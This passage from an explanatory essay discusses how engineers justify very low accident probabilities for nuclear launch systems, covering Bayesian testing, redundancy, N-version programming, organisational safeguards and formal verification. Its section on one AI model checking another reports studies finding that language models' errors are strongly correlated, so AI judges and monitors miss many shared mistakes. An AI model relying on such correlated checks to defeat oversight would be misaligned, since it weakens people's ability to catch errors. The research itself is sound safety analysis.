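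A small code-checking unit with no memory could therefore qualify for the exception, but a warning computer could not, because it processes sensor data continuously and testers have no independent rule that gives the right answer for every possible radar echo. Ashmore points out that even complete testing depends on the test hardware matching the real equipment and does not reveal mistakes in the requirements.

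### What prior evidence can add

Engineers usually know something about a program before they test it, such as how its developers worked and how similar programs have performed. They can use Bayesian statistics to combine this knowledge with test results. In 1993 Littlewood and his colleague Lorenzo Strigini worked out how much confidence a test can justify for someone who starts with almost no such knowledge. As Littlewood summarises the result, a system that has run for *t₀* hours without failure has only a 50 per cent chance of surviving another *t₀* hours.

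A simple extension shows what prior evidence would have to contribute. Suppose that the engineers' earlier knowledge is worth as much to them as *b* hours of failure-free testing. For a convenient mathematical form of prior belief, the chance that the system survives another *t* hours is

(b + t₀) ÷ (b + t₀ + t).

With no prior knowledge, *b* is zero, and the chance is one half when *t* equals *t₀*. To show a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in ten hours, *b* + *t₀* must come to about 10 billion hours. A year of testing provides 8,760 hours, so the engineers would have to get more than 99.9999 per cent of their confidence from what they believed before the test.

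Littlewood doubts that good development practice can justify so much confidence. He found little data on how reliable programs are when developers follow a particular method, and an average for the method would not show how reliable any one program is. For the protection software at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, experts had development records, intensive tests and an unusually large analysis of the code. They agreed that this evidence supported a rate of one failure in 1,000 demands, but not the original target of one in 10,000.

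In *conservative Bayesian* methods, such as one that Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues published in 2011, engineers state only the few beliefs they can defend, and the calculation assumes the worst about everything else. One method that Ladkin and Littlewood mention combines a record of operation with evidence that the program has no faults.

Suppose engineers are 90 per cent confident that a program is free of faults but have no idea how often it would fail if they were wrong. It then handles 10,000 test demands without failing. The worst case is a faulty program that fails about once in 10,000 demands, because one that failed much more often would probably have failed during the test, and one that failed much less often would add little risk. In this worst case, the chance of failure on the next demand is about one in 250,000, compared with about one in 10,000 for someone with no prior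 knowledge. Most of the improvement comes from the 90 per cent figure, which the engineers have to justify with evidence other than this test.

Littlewood applies similar reasoning to a complex safety system with a simple backup. If the complex system fails once in 10,000 demands, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the backup has any flaw, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in a million. This assumes that a flaw in the backup does not make the complex system more likely to fail. In a launch system, the equivalent would be a complicated computer behind a lock simple enough to be perfect. This would be much safer than the computer alone, but one in a million is still a thousand times higher than a failure rate of one in a billion per demand.

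### When the safety argument is wrong

The Fletcher Committee objected that the analysts behind the Minuteman figures may have overlooked the worst failure. This objection applies to any risk that engineers calculate instead of measuring. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) develops it into a general method for catastrophic risks, based on the same formula for the overall probability.

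Suppose that a safety analysis gives a one-in-a-billion chance of an accidental launch. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the analysis contains a serious error, and in that case the chance of a launch is one in 10,000. The overall chance is

0.999 × 10^−9 + 0.001 × 10^−4 ≈ 1.01 × 10^−7,

or about one in 10 million. This is a hundred times the calculated figure, and 99 per cent of it comes from the possibility of error. Engineers would therefore gain far more from having someone check the analysis than from lowering the calculated figure further.

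A one-in-a-thousand chance of error may be too low an assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all journals faced the same scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers would still go undetected. They also estimate that hospital staff get 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong.

An analysis can go wrong in its general theory, in its model of the particular system or in its calculations. Sandia's early fault trees had a faulty model because they relied on a false assumption about melting solder. If the chances of a serious error in the theory, the model and the calculations are one in 10,000, one in 100 and one in 1,000 respectively, the chance of at least one such error is about 1.1 per cent. In the launch example, that chance of error would raise the overall risk to about one in 900,000.

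Ord and colleagues argue that when the calculated risk is close to zero, the real risk can't be much lower but could be much higher if the calculation is wrong. They also argue that a second argument reaching the same conclusion on independent grounds would reduce this problem, because both arguments are less likely to be wrong together than either is alone.

The hardest number to estimate is the risk if the safety analysis is wrong. For weapon accidents, the historical record gives a pessimistic value of about 9 per cent. Suppose an analysis finds that a weapon meets the limit of one in a million per accident, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the analysis is wrong. If the risk in that case is 9 per cent, the overall risk is about one in 11,000 per accident. Modern weapons are almost certainly safer than the ones in the record, so the real figure should be lower, but the record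 cannot show how much lower.

### Sandia's figures and Stevens's doubts

Weaver argues that engineers can justify claims of one-in-a-million or one-in-a-billion odds for modern warheads, although they can no longer carry out nuclear tests. The safety parts are passive, so they work without power or a decision, and they fail in a safe state. Engineers model how the weapon would behave in fires and crashes, check the models against physical tests, and then multiply the failure probabilities of independent protective subsystems.

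This approach requires far fewer tests. By the rule of three, engineers need 3,000 tests without a failure to show that one safety device fails less than once in a thousand times. Two such devices need 6,000 tests, while testing the one-in-a-million claim directly would take 3 million. But the tests must represent the accidents that matter. Weaver also acknowledges that the independence this method relies on becomes harder to achieve as designs grow more complex, and that future accidents or studies may reveal gaps in what engineers know.

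William Stevens, who ran the Sandia department that developed these principles, was the senior safety official who wrote that the risks could never really be known. In *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, Stevens (2001) recalls fault trees that put the chance of an accident below one in 10 billion, although no statistics could exist to support the numbers in them. His staff once tried to find every way an electrical system could fail dangerously. To avoid using classified drawings, they invented an electric stove circuit with switches similar to those in early nuclear weapons. Using the laboratory's fastest scientific computer, they found that there were far too many possible failure paths to examine.

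Stevens's most important guideline for the new designs was therefore that their safety should not depend on arguments about probability. He wanted engineers to be able to put the safety parts on a table, state how each would behave in an accident and invite sceptics to prove them wrong.

Stevens and Weaver largely agree about how to build a safe weapon, but they disagree about whether a number can describe how safe it is. The physical evidence strongly supports the claim that a warhead whose weak link melts before its strong link is safer in a fire than one with a motor-driven switch. It gives much less support for putting the risk at one in a million rather than one in 100,000, because that figure depends on how often the engineers' assumptions fail in accidents nobody has tested.

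### A numerical ceiling on accidental launch

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, want governments to agree on a maximum probability of accidental nuclear launch. They suggest keeping it below one in 10 million per year, whatever combination of people, AI and older technology a country uses. They think a promise to keep humans in control is not enough, because a person can still act on a machine's mistake.

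Saltini and Pan base their approach on the regulation of nuclear power. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a target of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. Analysts compare reactor designs with such targets by drawing *event trees*, which start from a fault and trace what happens if each safeguard works or fails. Saltini and Pan would set similar targets for a launch system and use event trees to assess it. For example, a tree might start with an AI reporting a threat that does not exist. Another system might correct the error, or an officer might catch it by checking the original sensor data. If both safeguards fail, the false threat could lead to a recommendation to strike.

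Even without reliable numbers, such a tree would show where a launch system depends on a single safeguard. It would also let officials compare two designs using the same assumptions. If an AI component removes an independent check and adds nothing in return, officials don't need an exact probability to see that the risk has increased.

The ceiling is much harder to apply. Suppose that an AI reports a false threat once a year, a second system misses one in 1,000 of these errors, officers miss one in 100 of those that remain, and leaders act on one in 100 of the rest. On average, this would produce one accidental launch in 10 million years, which just meets the ceiling. But a false threat that gets past the second system may also look convincing to people. If officers and leaders each accept half of such reports, the risk is one in 4,000 per year, or 2,500 times the ceiling.

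Nobody could check the final figure against experience. About 80 years without an accidental or unauthorised nuclear detonation gives an upper bound on the risk of nearly 4 per cent per year. Showing that the risk is below one in 10 million per year would take 30 million years without such a detonation. The analysis could also contain errors, and with the same allowance for them as in the earlier launch example, a system that exactly met the ceiling on paper would have twice the permitted risk.

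A risk limit could also encourage governments to stop improving safety too early. Stevens describes a principle at Sandia that a design should receive no extra credit for being safer than the agreed limit. That makes sense if engineers can measure the risk, but not if the risk of a design that appears to meet the limit may be a hundred times higher than the limit allows. Adopting a limit also doesn't necessarily change the equipment. When Carl Walske issued the 1968 limits for nuclear weapons, he wrote that he expected no increase in development time or cost, yet Sandia's tests soon showed that the weapons needed new kinds of safety device.

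Saltini and Pan accept that governments may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They think trying to quantify it would still be worthwhile, because it would show that promises of human control are not enough.

The ceiling would be most useful for rejecting systems, since engineers can sometimes show that a risk is above it but cannot show that a risk is below it. American officers held three Threat Assessment Conferences over false alarms in 1979 and 1980, or about 1.5 a year. At that rate, a launch system could meet the ceiling only if its remaining safeguards let through no more than one false alarm in 15 million. Those safeguards stopped all three, but three successes in three trials rule out only failure rates above 63 per cent.

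## What redundancy can and cannot establish

Engineers can test a device enough to show that it fails less than once in a thousand uses, but not less than once in a billion. They try to reach the smaller figure through redundancy, which means using several devices to do the job of one. How much this helps depends on how many of the devices must agree before the system acts, and on how often they fail together.

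### How many channels must agree

Suppose a channel is a computer that either passes on a launch command or blocks it. When there is no valid order, it wrongly passes on a command one time in 1,000, and it wrongly blocks valid orders at the same rate. The table compares four arrangements of such channels, assuming they fail independently.

| Channels that must agree | Wrongful actions per million occasions | Failures to act per million valid orders |
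|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Either of two | 1,999 | 1 |
| Both of two | 1 | 1,999 |
| Two of three | 3 | 3 |

Suppose two channels err independently, each with probability 0.001. If both must agree before the system acts, a wrongful action requires two errors, and the chance of that is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. But either channel can now block a valid order, and the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999², or about 1 in 500. Requiring agreement therefore makes wrongful actions less likely but makes failures to carry out valid orders more likely. Letting either channel act alone has the opposite effect.

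Requiring two of three improves both figures, because one faulty channel can neither cause an action nor prevent one. If each channel errs with probability *p*, the chance that at least two err is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³,

or about three in a million. A Minuteman squadron needs votes from two of its five control centres. With the same illustrative figures, it would act wrongly about 10 times in a million, but would fail to carry out a valid order only once in 200 billion. That suits a force that expects to lose control centres in an attack.

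The device that counts the votes can undo much of this gain. If it wrongly releases a command once in 100,000 times, it causes more than three times as many wrong actions as the three channels whose votes it counts.

A designer who cares most about preventing wrongful activation can require three independent barriers to open before the system acts. If each opens wrongly one time in 1,000, all three do so with probability 0.001³, or one in a billion. But if each also fails to open for a valid order one time in 1,000, about one valid order in 330 will be blocked.

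### When channels fail together

All these figures assume that channels fail independently. A *common-cause failure*, in which several channels fail from a shared cause, violates that assumption. The cause might be a power cut, a fire or the same programming error in every computer.

Suppose that 5 per cent of each channel's wrongful actions come from a cause that affects all the channels at once, while the other 95 per cent remain independent. If both of two channels must agree, the chance of a wrongful action is

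0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000050 + 0.000001,

or about 1 in 20,000. This is about 50 times the original figure, and shared failures account for 98 per cent of it.

| Channels that must agree | Wrongful action if failures are independent | Wrongful action if 5 per cent are shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 19,600 |
| Two of three | 1 in 334,000 | 1 in 19,000 |
| All three | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 20,000 |

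A third barrier now adds almost nothing. For the chance of all three barriers failing to be close to one in a billion, at most about one in a million of each barrier's failures could be shared with the others, and nobody could measure a fraction that small by testing.

Engineers can make some hardware failures nearly independent. Butler and Finelli list the usual precautions: separate housings, separate power supplies, electrical isolation and shielding from the surroundings. Warhead designers similarly give the two strong links different signal patterns. These measures protect against physical causes that engineers understand, but not against design faults, such as the one that shut down both the main NATS system and its backup in 2023.

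### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

One possible remedy is to have separate teams write different programs from the same specification and let the programs vote. Its supporters, led by Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, called this *N-version programming*. Airbus used two different programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310. Swedish State Railways used two for signalling around Gothenburg and turned the signals red when the programs disagreed. Stopping is safe for a train, but a launch system that stops whenever its programs disagree meets only the never requirement.

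Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. In a simplified missile-defence problem, each program read simulated radar echoes, checked 15 geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions without discussing the work with one another. A version entered the experiment only after passing 200 random tests.

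Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million inputs and compared its results with those of a separate, heavily tested program. Six versions never failed, the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of inputs, and the average failure rate was 0.07 per cent. But at least two versions failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the versions had failed independently at the same rates, this would have happened about 126 times. On two inputs, eight versions failed. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently at the 99 per cent confidence level.

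About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program, and every shared fault that had been examined appeared in programs from both universities. Some were elementary mistakes. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is 0 degrees if that point is at an end and 180 degrees if it is in the middle. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case.

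Avizienis and three of his former students attacked the experiment for years. They argued that the programmers were students following no set method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that the problem was too small. They added that their own experiments, which used a more disciplined process, had found few identical faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that an earlier UCLA experiment had reported an average failure rate of 0.27, far worse than theirs, though they conceded that its tests may have been chosen for difficulty. They also said that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* reports a NASA experiment that did test independence, using 20 programs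 from four universities, and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson. One of the critics was on the NASA team. The paper notes that the independence of hardware parts that wear out does not automatically carry over to software.

The reply is convincing on the main point, but one criticism matters for launch systems. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if the faulty versions agree on it. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed. Both are right, because giving no answer breaks the always requirement but not the never requirement. Knight and Leveson also counted a program as failing if any of its 241 results was wrong, and only one of those results was the launch decision, so the 1,255 shared failures were not all wrongful launches. But Joseph's distinction does not help with the launch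 decision, because two programs that both get a yes-or-no question wrong must give the same answer.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, voting among three versions of a program reduced the average failure rate to 40 in a million, about 17 times lower than a single version's. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been about one in a million.

### Why separate programmers fail on the same inputs

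Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee of NASA had explained in 1985 why programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written program fails on input *x*. A program's overall failure rate *p* is the average of θ(x) over all inputs. Two separately written programs both fail on input *x* with probability θ(x)², and the average of this over all inputs is

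p² + Var(θ),

where Var(θ) is the variance of θ, a measure of how much difficulty differs between inputs. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in every other case the programs fail together more often than independence predicts.

For example, suppose that 99 per cent of inputs are easy and never cause a failure, while each of the remaining 1 per cent causes one program in ten to fail. Any one program then fails on average once in 1,000 inputs. Two programs both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1², or once in 10,000 inputs, which is a hundred times the rate expected if their failures were independent. This happens even though the programmers have not copied each other or misread the specification, because failures occur only on hard inputs, where the second program has a one-in-ten chance of failing too.

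Knight and Leveson's students fit this account, since they gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

By the same reasoning, a second channel is most useful when it fails on different inputs from the first. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to programs written by different methods, where the inputs that are hard for each program may differ. If the inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other, the two programs can fail together less often than independent ones. Requiring both infrared and radar evidence of an attack relies on this effect, but programs that two teams write from the same document have no comparable physical reason to fail on different inputs.

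### A century without a shared failure

Engineers cannot establish by testing that their particular versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli show why with an example in which each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. If the failures were independent, the two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours.

In a hundred years of continuous testing, or about 876,000 hours, each version would fail about nine times, but there is about a 92 per cent chance that the engineers would see no shared failure. They might conclude that the versions fail independently and calculate a failure rate of 3 in 10 billion hours for a system of three. The true rate is more than 300 times higher. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one shared failure, they would have to test for about 3,400 years.

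For a system of three voting versions to fail less than once in a billion hours, each pair of versions must fail together less than once in a billion hours. Measuring the failure rate of a pair directly takes as long as testing one extremely reliable program. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can show that moderately reliable versions do not fail independently, but can never establish independence for software reliable enough to control an aircraft or arm a warhead.

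In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood propose a way to avoid measuring shared failures. They use an arrangement Littlewood had described, which pairs a complex channel with one so simple that it may have no flaws. Engineers can multiply the complex channel's failure rate by the chance that the simple channel has a flaw, because whether the simple channel has a flaw doesn't depend on the input.

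The difficulty is then estimating the chance of a flaw. Burns and Littlewood warn that an expert's estimates of the two figures may depend on each other, for example if both rest on the same mistaken idea of how the system works. An error in the requirements would also affect both channels. In their case of computers that must respond before a deadline, both channels could meet a deadline that was too late to keep an aircraft stable.

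### When one AI model checks another

AI coding agents have made it easy to produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with agents in place of students and obtained 48 working versions in three programming languages. At least two versions failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the versions failed independently.

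Most of the faults concerned two of the 15 conditions, which involve the smallest circle that contains three points. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is too large when the points form a long, flat triangle. Changing the programming language or the agent did not remove the error.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three, and 68 per cent of all possible groups had none. But the groups that failed did so on an average of about 416 inputs, close to the maximum of 419. In effect, a group either avoided the shared error or gave the wrong answer nearly every time it arose. A fault that appears on 419 inputs in a million has a 92 per cent chance of going undetected in 200 acceptance tests, so engineers could easily choose a bad group without knowing it.

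Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar limit when they tested twelve language models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44 per cent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was 24 per cent. Shared failures were also more pronounced on extreme inputs, though the larger number of such tests may explain part of the difference.

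The same problem arises when developers use one model to check another's answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, rather than the 33 per cent expected from random guesses. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

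Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how strongly errors were correlated among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. The models had to pick the better of two answers, and each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. The correlation was 0.56, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 would mean that they always erred together.

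If two models each err with probability *p*, and their errors have correlation ρ, then the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong is

p + ρ(1 − p).

If two models each err 8 per cent of the time (*p* = 0.08) and the correlation between their errors is 0.56 (ρ), the probability that one errs when the other does is about 0.60. A checker that is right 92 per cent of the time therefore catches only about 40 per cent of the other model's mistakes, compared with 92 per cent if their errors were independent.

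A less accurate checker can catch more errors, but it may also reject many more correct answers. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of smaller models with openly published weights. The smaller models were right about 66 per cent of the time. On those averages, a small model would catch about 55 per cent of a leading model's errors and reject about a third of its correct answers, compared with 3 or 4 per cent for a second leading model. A coin toss would catch almost as many errors as the small model and reject half of the correct answers. In a launch system, the small model would meet the never requirement slightly better than a second leading model would, but it would meet the always requirement much less well.

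Adding more models does not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge whether one sentence followed from another. If *k* models' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their votes contain about as much information as

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. For Kohli's nine models, with a correlation of 0.39, this is about 2.2. It would never exceed 2.6, however many similar models joined the panel. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Some of these sentences were ambiguous, and Kohli counted whatever most of 100 people had answered as correct, so a few of the "errors" may be reasonable readings.

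A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer to 98 per cent of them. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), extra AI judges can make a system more likely to accept a wrong answer if they have the same blind spots.

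However, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* that majority voting improved models' checks of long research reports and coding sessions, though each extra vote helped less. Together with the results of Ron and colleagues, this supports using several models to improve average performance, but it does not justify multiplying their error rates together.

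Developers can also look for models that fail differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing their written answers together, which shows how much structure the texts share. The least similar pairs had about half as many excess shared errors as the most similar ones. That is still too much overlap to support a claim that the chance of failure is one in a million.

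Assessing an attack warning is more like forecasting than answering multiple-choice questions, and models' errors seem to overlap more in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If a warning system used one model to identify missiles and another to check it, an unusual cloud could easily mislead both, so a radar would be a better check than the second model.

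### Organisations as channels

People also serve as redundant channels, as when a second officer checks the first or one command post checks another. The same arithmetic applies, but people know about the other safeguards and change their behaviour because of them.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Perrow, who had studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, attributed such accidents to a combination of two properties. One is *interactive complexity*, which means that parts affect one another in ways that nobody foresaw and operators cannot see. The other is *tight coupling*, which means that one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. Either is manageable alone, but a system with both should be expected to have an occasional disaster,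 which is why Perrow called such accidents "normal". Redundancy can increase the danger, because every added safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest.

Weaver describes how several problems combined to start and feed a fire in a Minuteman silo in Wyoming in 2008: a power interruption, a battery charger that leaked hydrogen, poor ventilation, a flammable shotgun case and duct tape on the missile's cables. The fire also destroyed a sensor's wiring. Nobody knew about the fire until five days later, when a crew came to investigate the sensor's faulty reading. The missile and warhead were mostly undamaged.

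The political scientist Scott Sagan tested Perrow's theory on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Because no accidental nuclear war had happened, these forces looked like a hard test for a pessimistic theory. Sagan found a long series of close calls in the records, and in several of them a safeguard had created a new way for the system to fail.

The clearest example is the B-52 that crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968. The Air Force kept a bomber flying near the base's warning radar so that, if commanders lost contact with the radar, the crew could see whether the cause was an attack or a broken cable. The bomber was a second channel for checking the radar, and it carried four hydrogen bombs. It caught fire and crashed about seven miles from the runway. If it had hit the radar station, commanders could have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at once, possibly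 after an explosion, and this would have looked very much like the start of a Soviet attack.

Another case occurred during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard in Duluth, Minnesota, fired at a figure climbing the fence of a military site, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm linked to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway.

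Sagan later described how redundancy among people can fail even without an accident of this kind. People who know that someone else is checking may check less carefully. Suppose an officer working alone misses one error in 100. Two such officers, if independent, would together miss one in 10,000. But if each relaxes and misses one in ten, together they miss one in 100, the same as one officer working alone. An organisation may also respond to extra safeguards by taking more risks, as drivers might drive faster on a road with better barriers.

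Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, reached more hopeful conclusions from studying air traffic control, a nuclear power company and US Navy aircraft carriers, which they called *high-reliability organisations*. On a carrier, inexperienced crews launch and land jets on a short, crowded, moving deck, yet serious accidents are rare. The researchers credited constant training, leaders who put safety first, and a culture in which junior sailors can halt a landing if they see something wrong. They also found that people watched one another's work closely and stepped in early, so redundancy did not make them careless.

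La Porte objected in 1994 that Sagan had made a straw man of this research. The group had described how some organisations avoid most accidents, not claimed that good organisation could prevent all of them. Sagan's evidence also has a weakness, because every close call in the book ended without a detonation or a war, and in many of them another safeguard worked. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how far to trust the record.

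Sagan has the better case on nuclear launch. An aircraft carrier's crew lands planes day and night and quickly learns from its mistakes, whereas launch crews can only rehearse, and secrecy and fear of blame discourage people from reporting errors. Even the carriers' record could not establish failure rates as low as launch systems need. By the rule of three, 100,000 landings without a given kind of accident would show only that its rate is below 3 in 100,000. Multiplying that rate by a similar one for a second crew would be valid only if the two crews failed independently, but they share the same training, procedures and commanders.

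## What formal verification proves

Formal verification proves mathematically that a system, as its engineers have described it, can never do certain things. Unlike testing and redundancy, it does not depend on estimating how often the system fails.

The description, called a *model*, lists the states the system can be in and the steps that take it from one to another. A program can serve as its own model if engineers also define exactly what each instruction does. The proof compares the model with a specification, the written statement of what the system must and must not do. *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification* (Symons and Horner, 2019) defines the verification problem as determining whether a given piece of software satisfies a given specification.

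A proof can cover far more cases than testing can. Symons and Horner consider a 1,000-line program with a two-way branch every ten lines, which gives 2^100, or about 10^30, possible paths. Testing one path per second would take about 3 trillion times the age of the universe. A proof doesn't have to follow each path separately. If only one line can send a launch command, and the program always checks the launch code just before that line, it doesn't matter which path led there.

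### A launch interlock with sixteen states

An interlock is a device that blocks an action until certain conditions hold. Suppose a launch interlock has four variables, *enable*, *vote A*, *vote B* and *fire*, each of which is 0 or 1. All four start at 0, and only five steps can change them.

| Step | Effect |
|---|---|
| Enable | Sets *enable* to 1 |
| Crew A votes | Sets *vote A* to 1 |
| Crew B votes | Sets *vote B* to 1 |
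| Fire | Sets *fire* to 1, but only if the other three variables are all 1 |
| Reset | Sets all four variables to 0 |

The specification is that whenever *fire* is 1, *enable* and both votes are 1 too:

fire → enable ∧ vote A ∧ vote B.

The four variables have 16 possible combinations. The rule forbids the seven in which *fire* is 1 and at least one other variable is 0.

One way to prove the rule is *model checking*, in which a computer searches all the states the system can reach. It begins with the initial state, applies every possible step, and does the same for each new state until it finds no more. Here it finds nine states: the eight in which *fire* is 0, and the one in which all four variables are 1. None of them breaks the rule.

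Engineers can also prove the rule without listing the states. It holds at the start, because *fire* is 0. If it holds before a step, it also holds afterward. Enabling and voting never change *fire* or set anything to 0, so they can't break the rule. The fire step works only when the other three variables are 1, and a reset sets *fire* to 0. The rule therefore holds after any number of steps in any order. Engineers use the term *invariant* for a statement that every step preserves.

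Suppose a programmer forgets to clear *vote A* in the reset step. If crew A votes and someone then resets the system, *vote A* stays at 1. Crew B could later enable the system, vote and fire without a new vote from crew A. The proof would still succeed despite this fault, because the rule only requires *vote A* to be 1 when the interlock fires.

What the designers really want is that the interlock fires only if both crews have voted since the last reset. To state this, they add two record-keeping variables to the model, which note whether each crew has voted since then. The model checker now finds a *counterexample*, a sequence of steps that breaks the new rule:

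1. Crew A votes.
2. A reset clears everything except *vote A*.
3. Someone enables the system.
4. Crew B votes.
5. The interlock fires, although crew A has not voted since the reset.

No shorter sequence breaks the rule. The counterexample also shows the programmer which step is faulty, and once the programmer changes the reset to clear *vote A*, the check succeeds.

Proving the new rule by hand is harder. The rule holds in a state where *enable* and both votes are 1, *fire* is 0, and the record shows no vote from crew A, but the next step could break it. The corrected interlock can never reach that state, but the proof has to show this. The designers therefore also prove that each vote always matches its record. This is an invariant because voting sets a vote and its record to 1 and a reset sets them both to 0, and it rules out that state.

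Finally, suppose a cosmic ray hits the corrected interlock while every variable is 0 and flips *fire* to 1. The machine fires without any votes. The theorem is still true, because it covers only sequences of the five listed steps, and a bit flip is not one of them. If the designers add the flip to the model as a sixth step, the checker finds a one-step counterexample. They could then store three copies of *fire*, act on the majority, and prove that one flip cannot fire the missile. That proof would assume that the machine repairs the first flip before a second occurs.

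### Searching states or building a proof

Model checking is automatic, but each extra on-off variable doubles the number of possible states. A controller with one kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states. Model checkers handle such large numbers partly by using one formula to represent a huge set of states. According to Symons and Horner, they have verified protocols with millions of states and hardware circuits with at least 10^50. One also found errors in a control system meant to protect buildings from earthquakes, including some that would have made the buildings less resistant.

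In *theorem proving*, people construct the argument themselves, usually with a program called a proof assistant that checks every step. This works however many states there are. If the interlock needed votes from *n* crews, the same argument would prove the rule for every value of *n*, while an ordinary model checker would have to check each value separately. However, someone has to find the argument, and failing to find one does not show that the system is unsafe. A model checker that completes its search always gives an answer.

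### What seL4 and CompCert prove

The largest proofs about working software have mostly come from theorem proving. One example is the proof of seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. A fault in a kernel can undermine every program on the computer. In 2009 an Australian team proved that seL4's C code always follows its specification. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe this as, to their knowledge, the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel.

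The team worked in two stages, using an abstract specification of what each request to the kernel does and a more detailed version that adds the data structures and algorithms. They first proved that the detailed version does nothing the abstract one doesn't allow, then that the C code does nothing the detailed version doesn't allow. With this method, called *refinement*, engineers can prove many properties of the short abstract specification and know that they also hold for the code. About 80 per cent of the properties that Klein and colleagues proved were related to invariants. For example, a change to one list in memory required them to show that no other part of the kernel could corrupt that list.

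Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, says that the proof covers 7,500 lines of C and is about 200,000 lines long. The whole project, including design, documentation and new research, took about 25 person-years. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe later proofs that extended the result to the compiled program and to the kernel's control over which programs can access what. The seL4 developers have not proved every property for every type of processor.

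seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the proofs. The table gives the main ones, with an example of how each could fail.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The assembly code, about 340 lines on ARM processors, is correct | A programmer made a mistake in it |
| The hardware works as the model predicts | A chip is faulty or overheats |
| The start-up code, about 1,200 lines, leaves the kernel in a correct state | The kernel loads incorrectly |
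| Devices that can write directly to memory behave properly | A network card overwrites part of the kernel |
| The model includes every channel through which secrets can leak | A program infers a secret from how long an operation takes |

The last assumption matters only for the proof of confidentiality, and the seL4 developers acknowledge that it is false because the model leaves out timing. They also note that the proof's predictions no longer apply if a cosmic ray changes the memory. The list of assumptions is still valuable because reviewers can concentrate on a few specific questions instead of thousands of lines of code.

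In a launch system, these proofs could show that a faulty display program cannot overwrite the memory of the program that checks launch codes. Proving that the code-checking program accepts only the right codes would require a separate specification and proof for that program.

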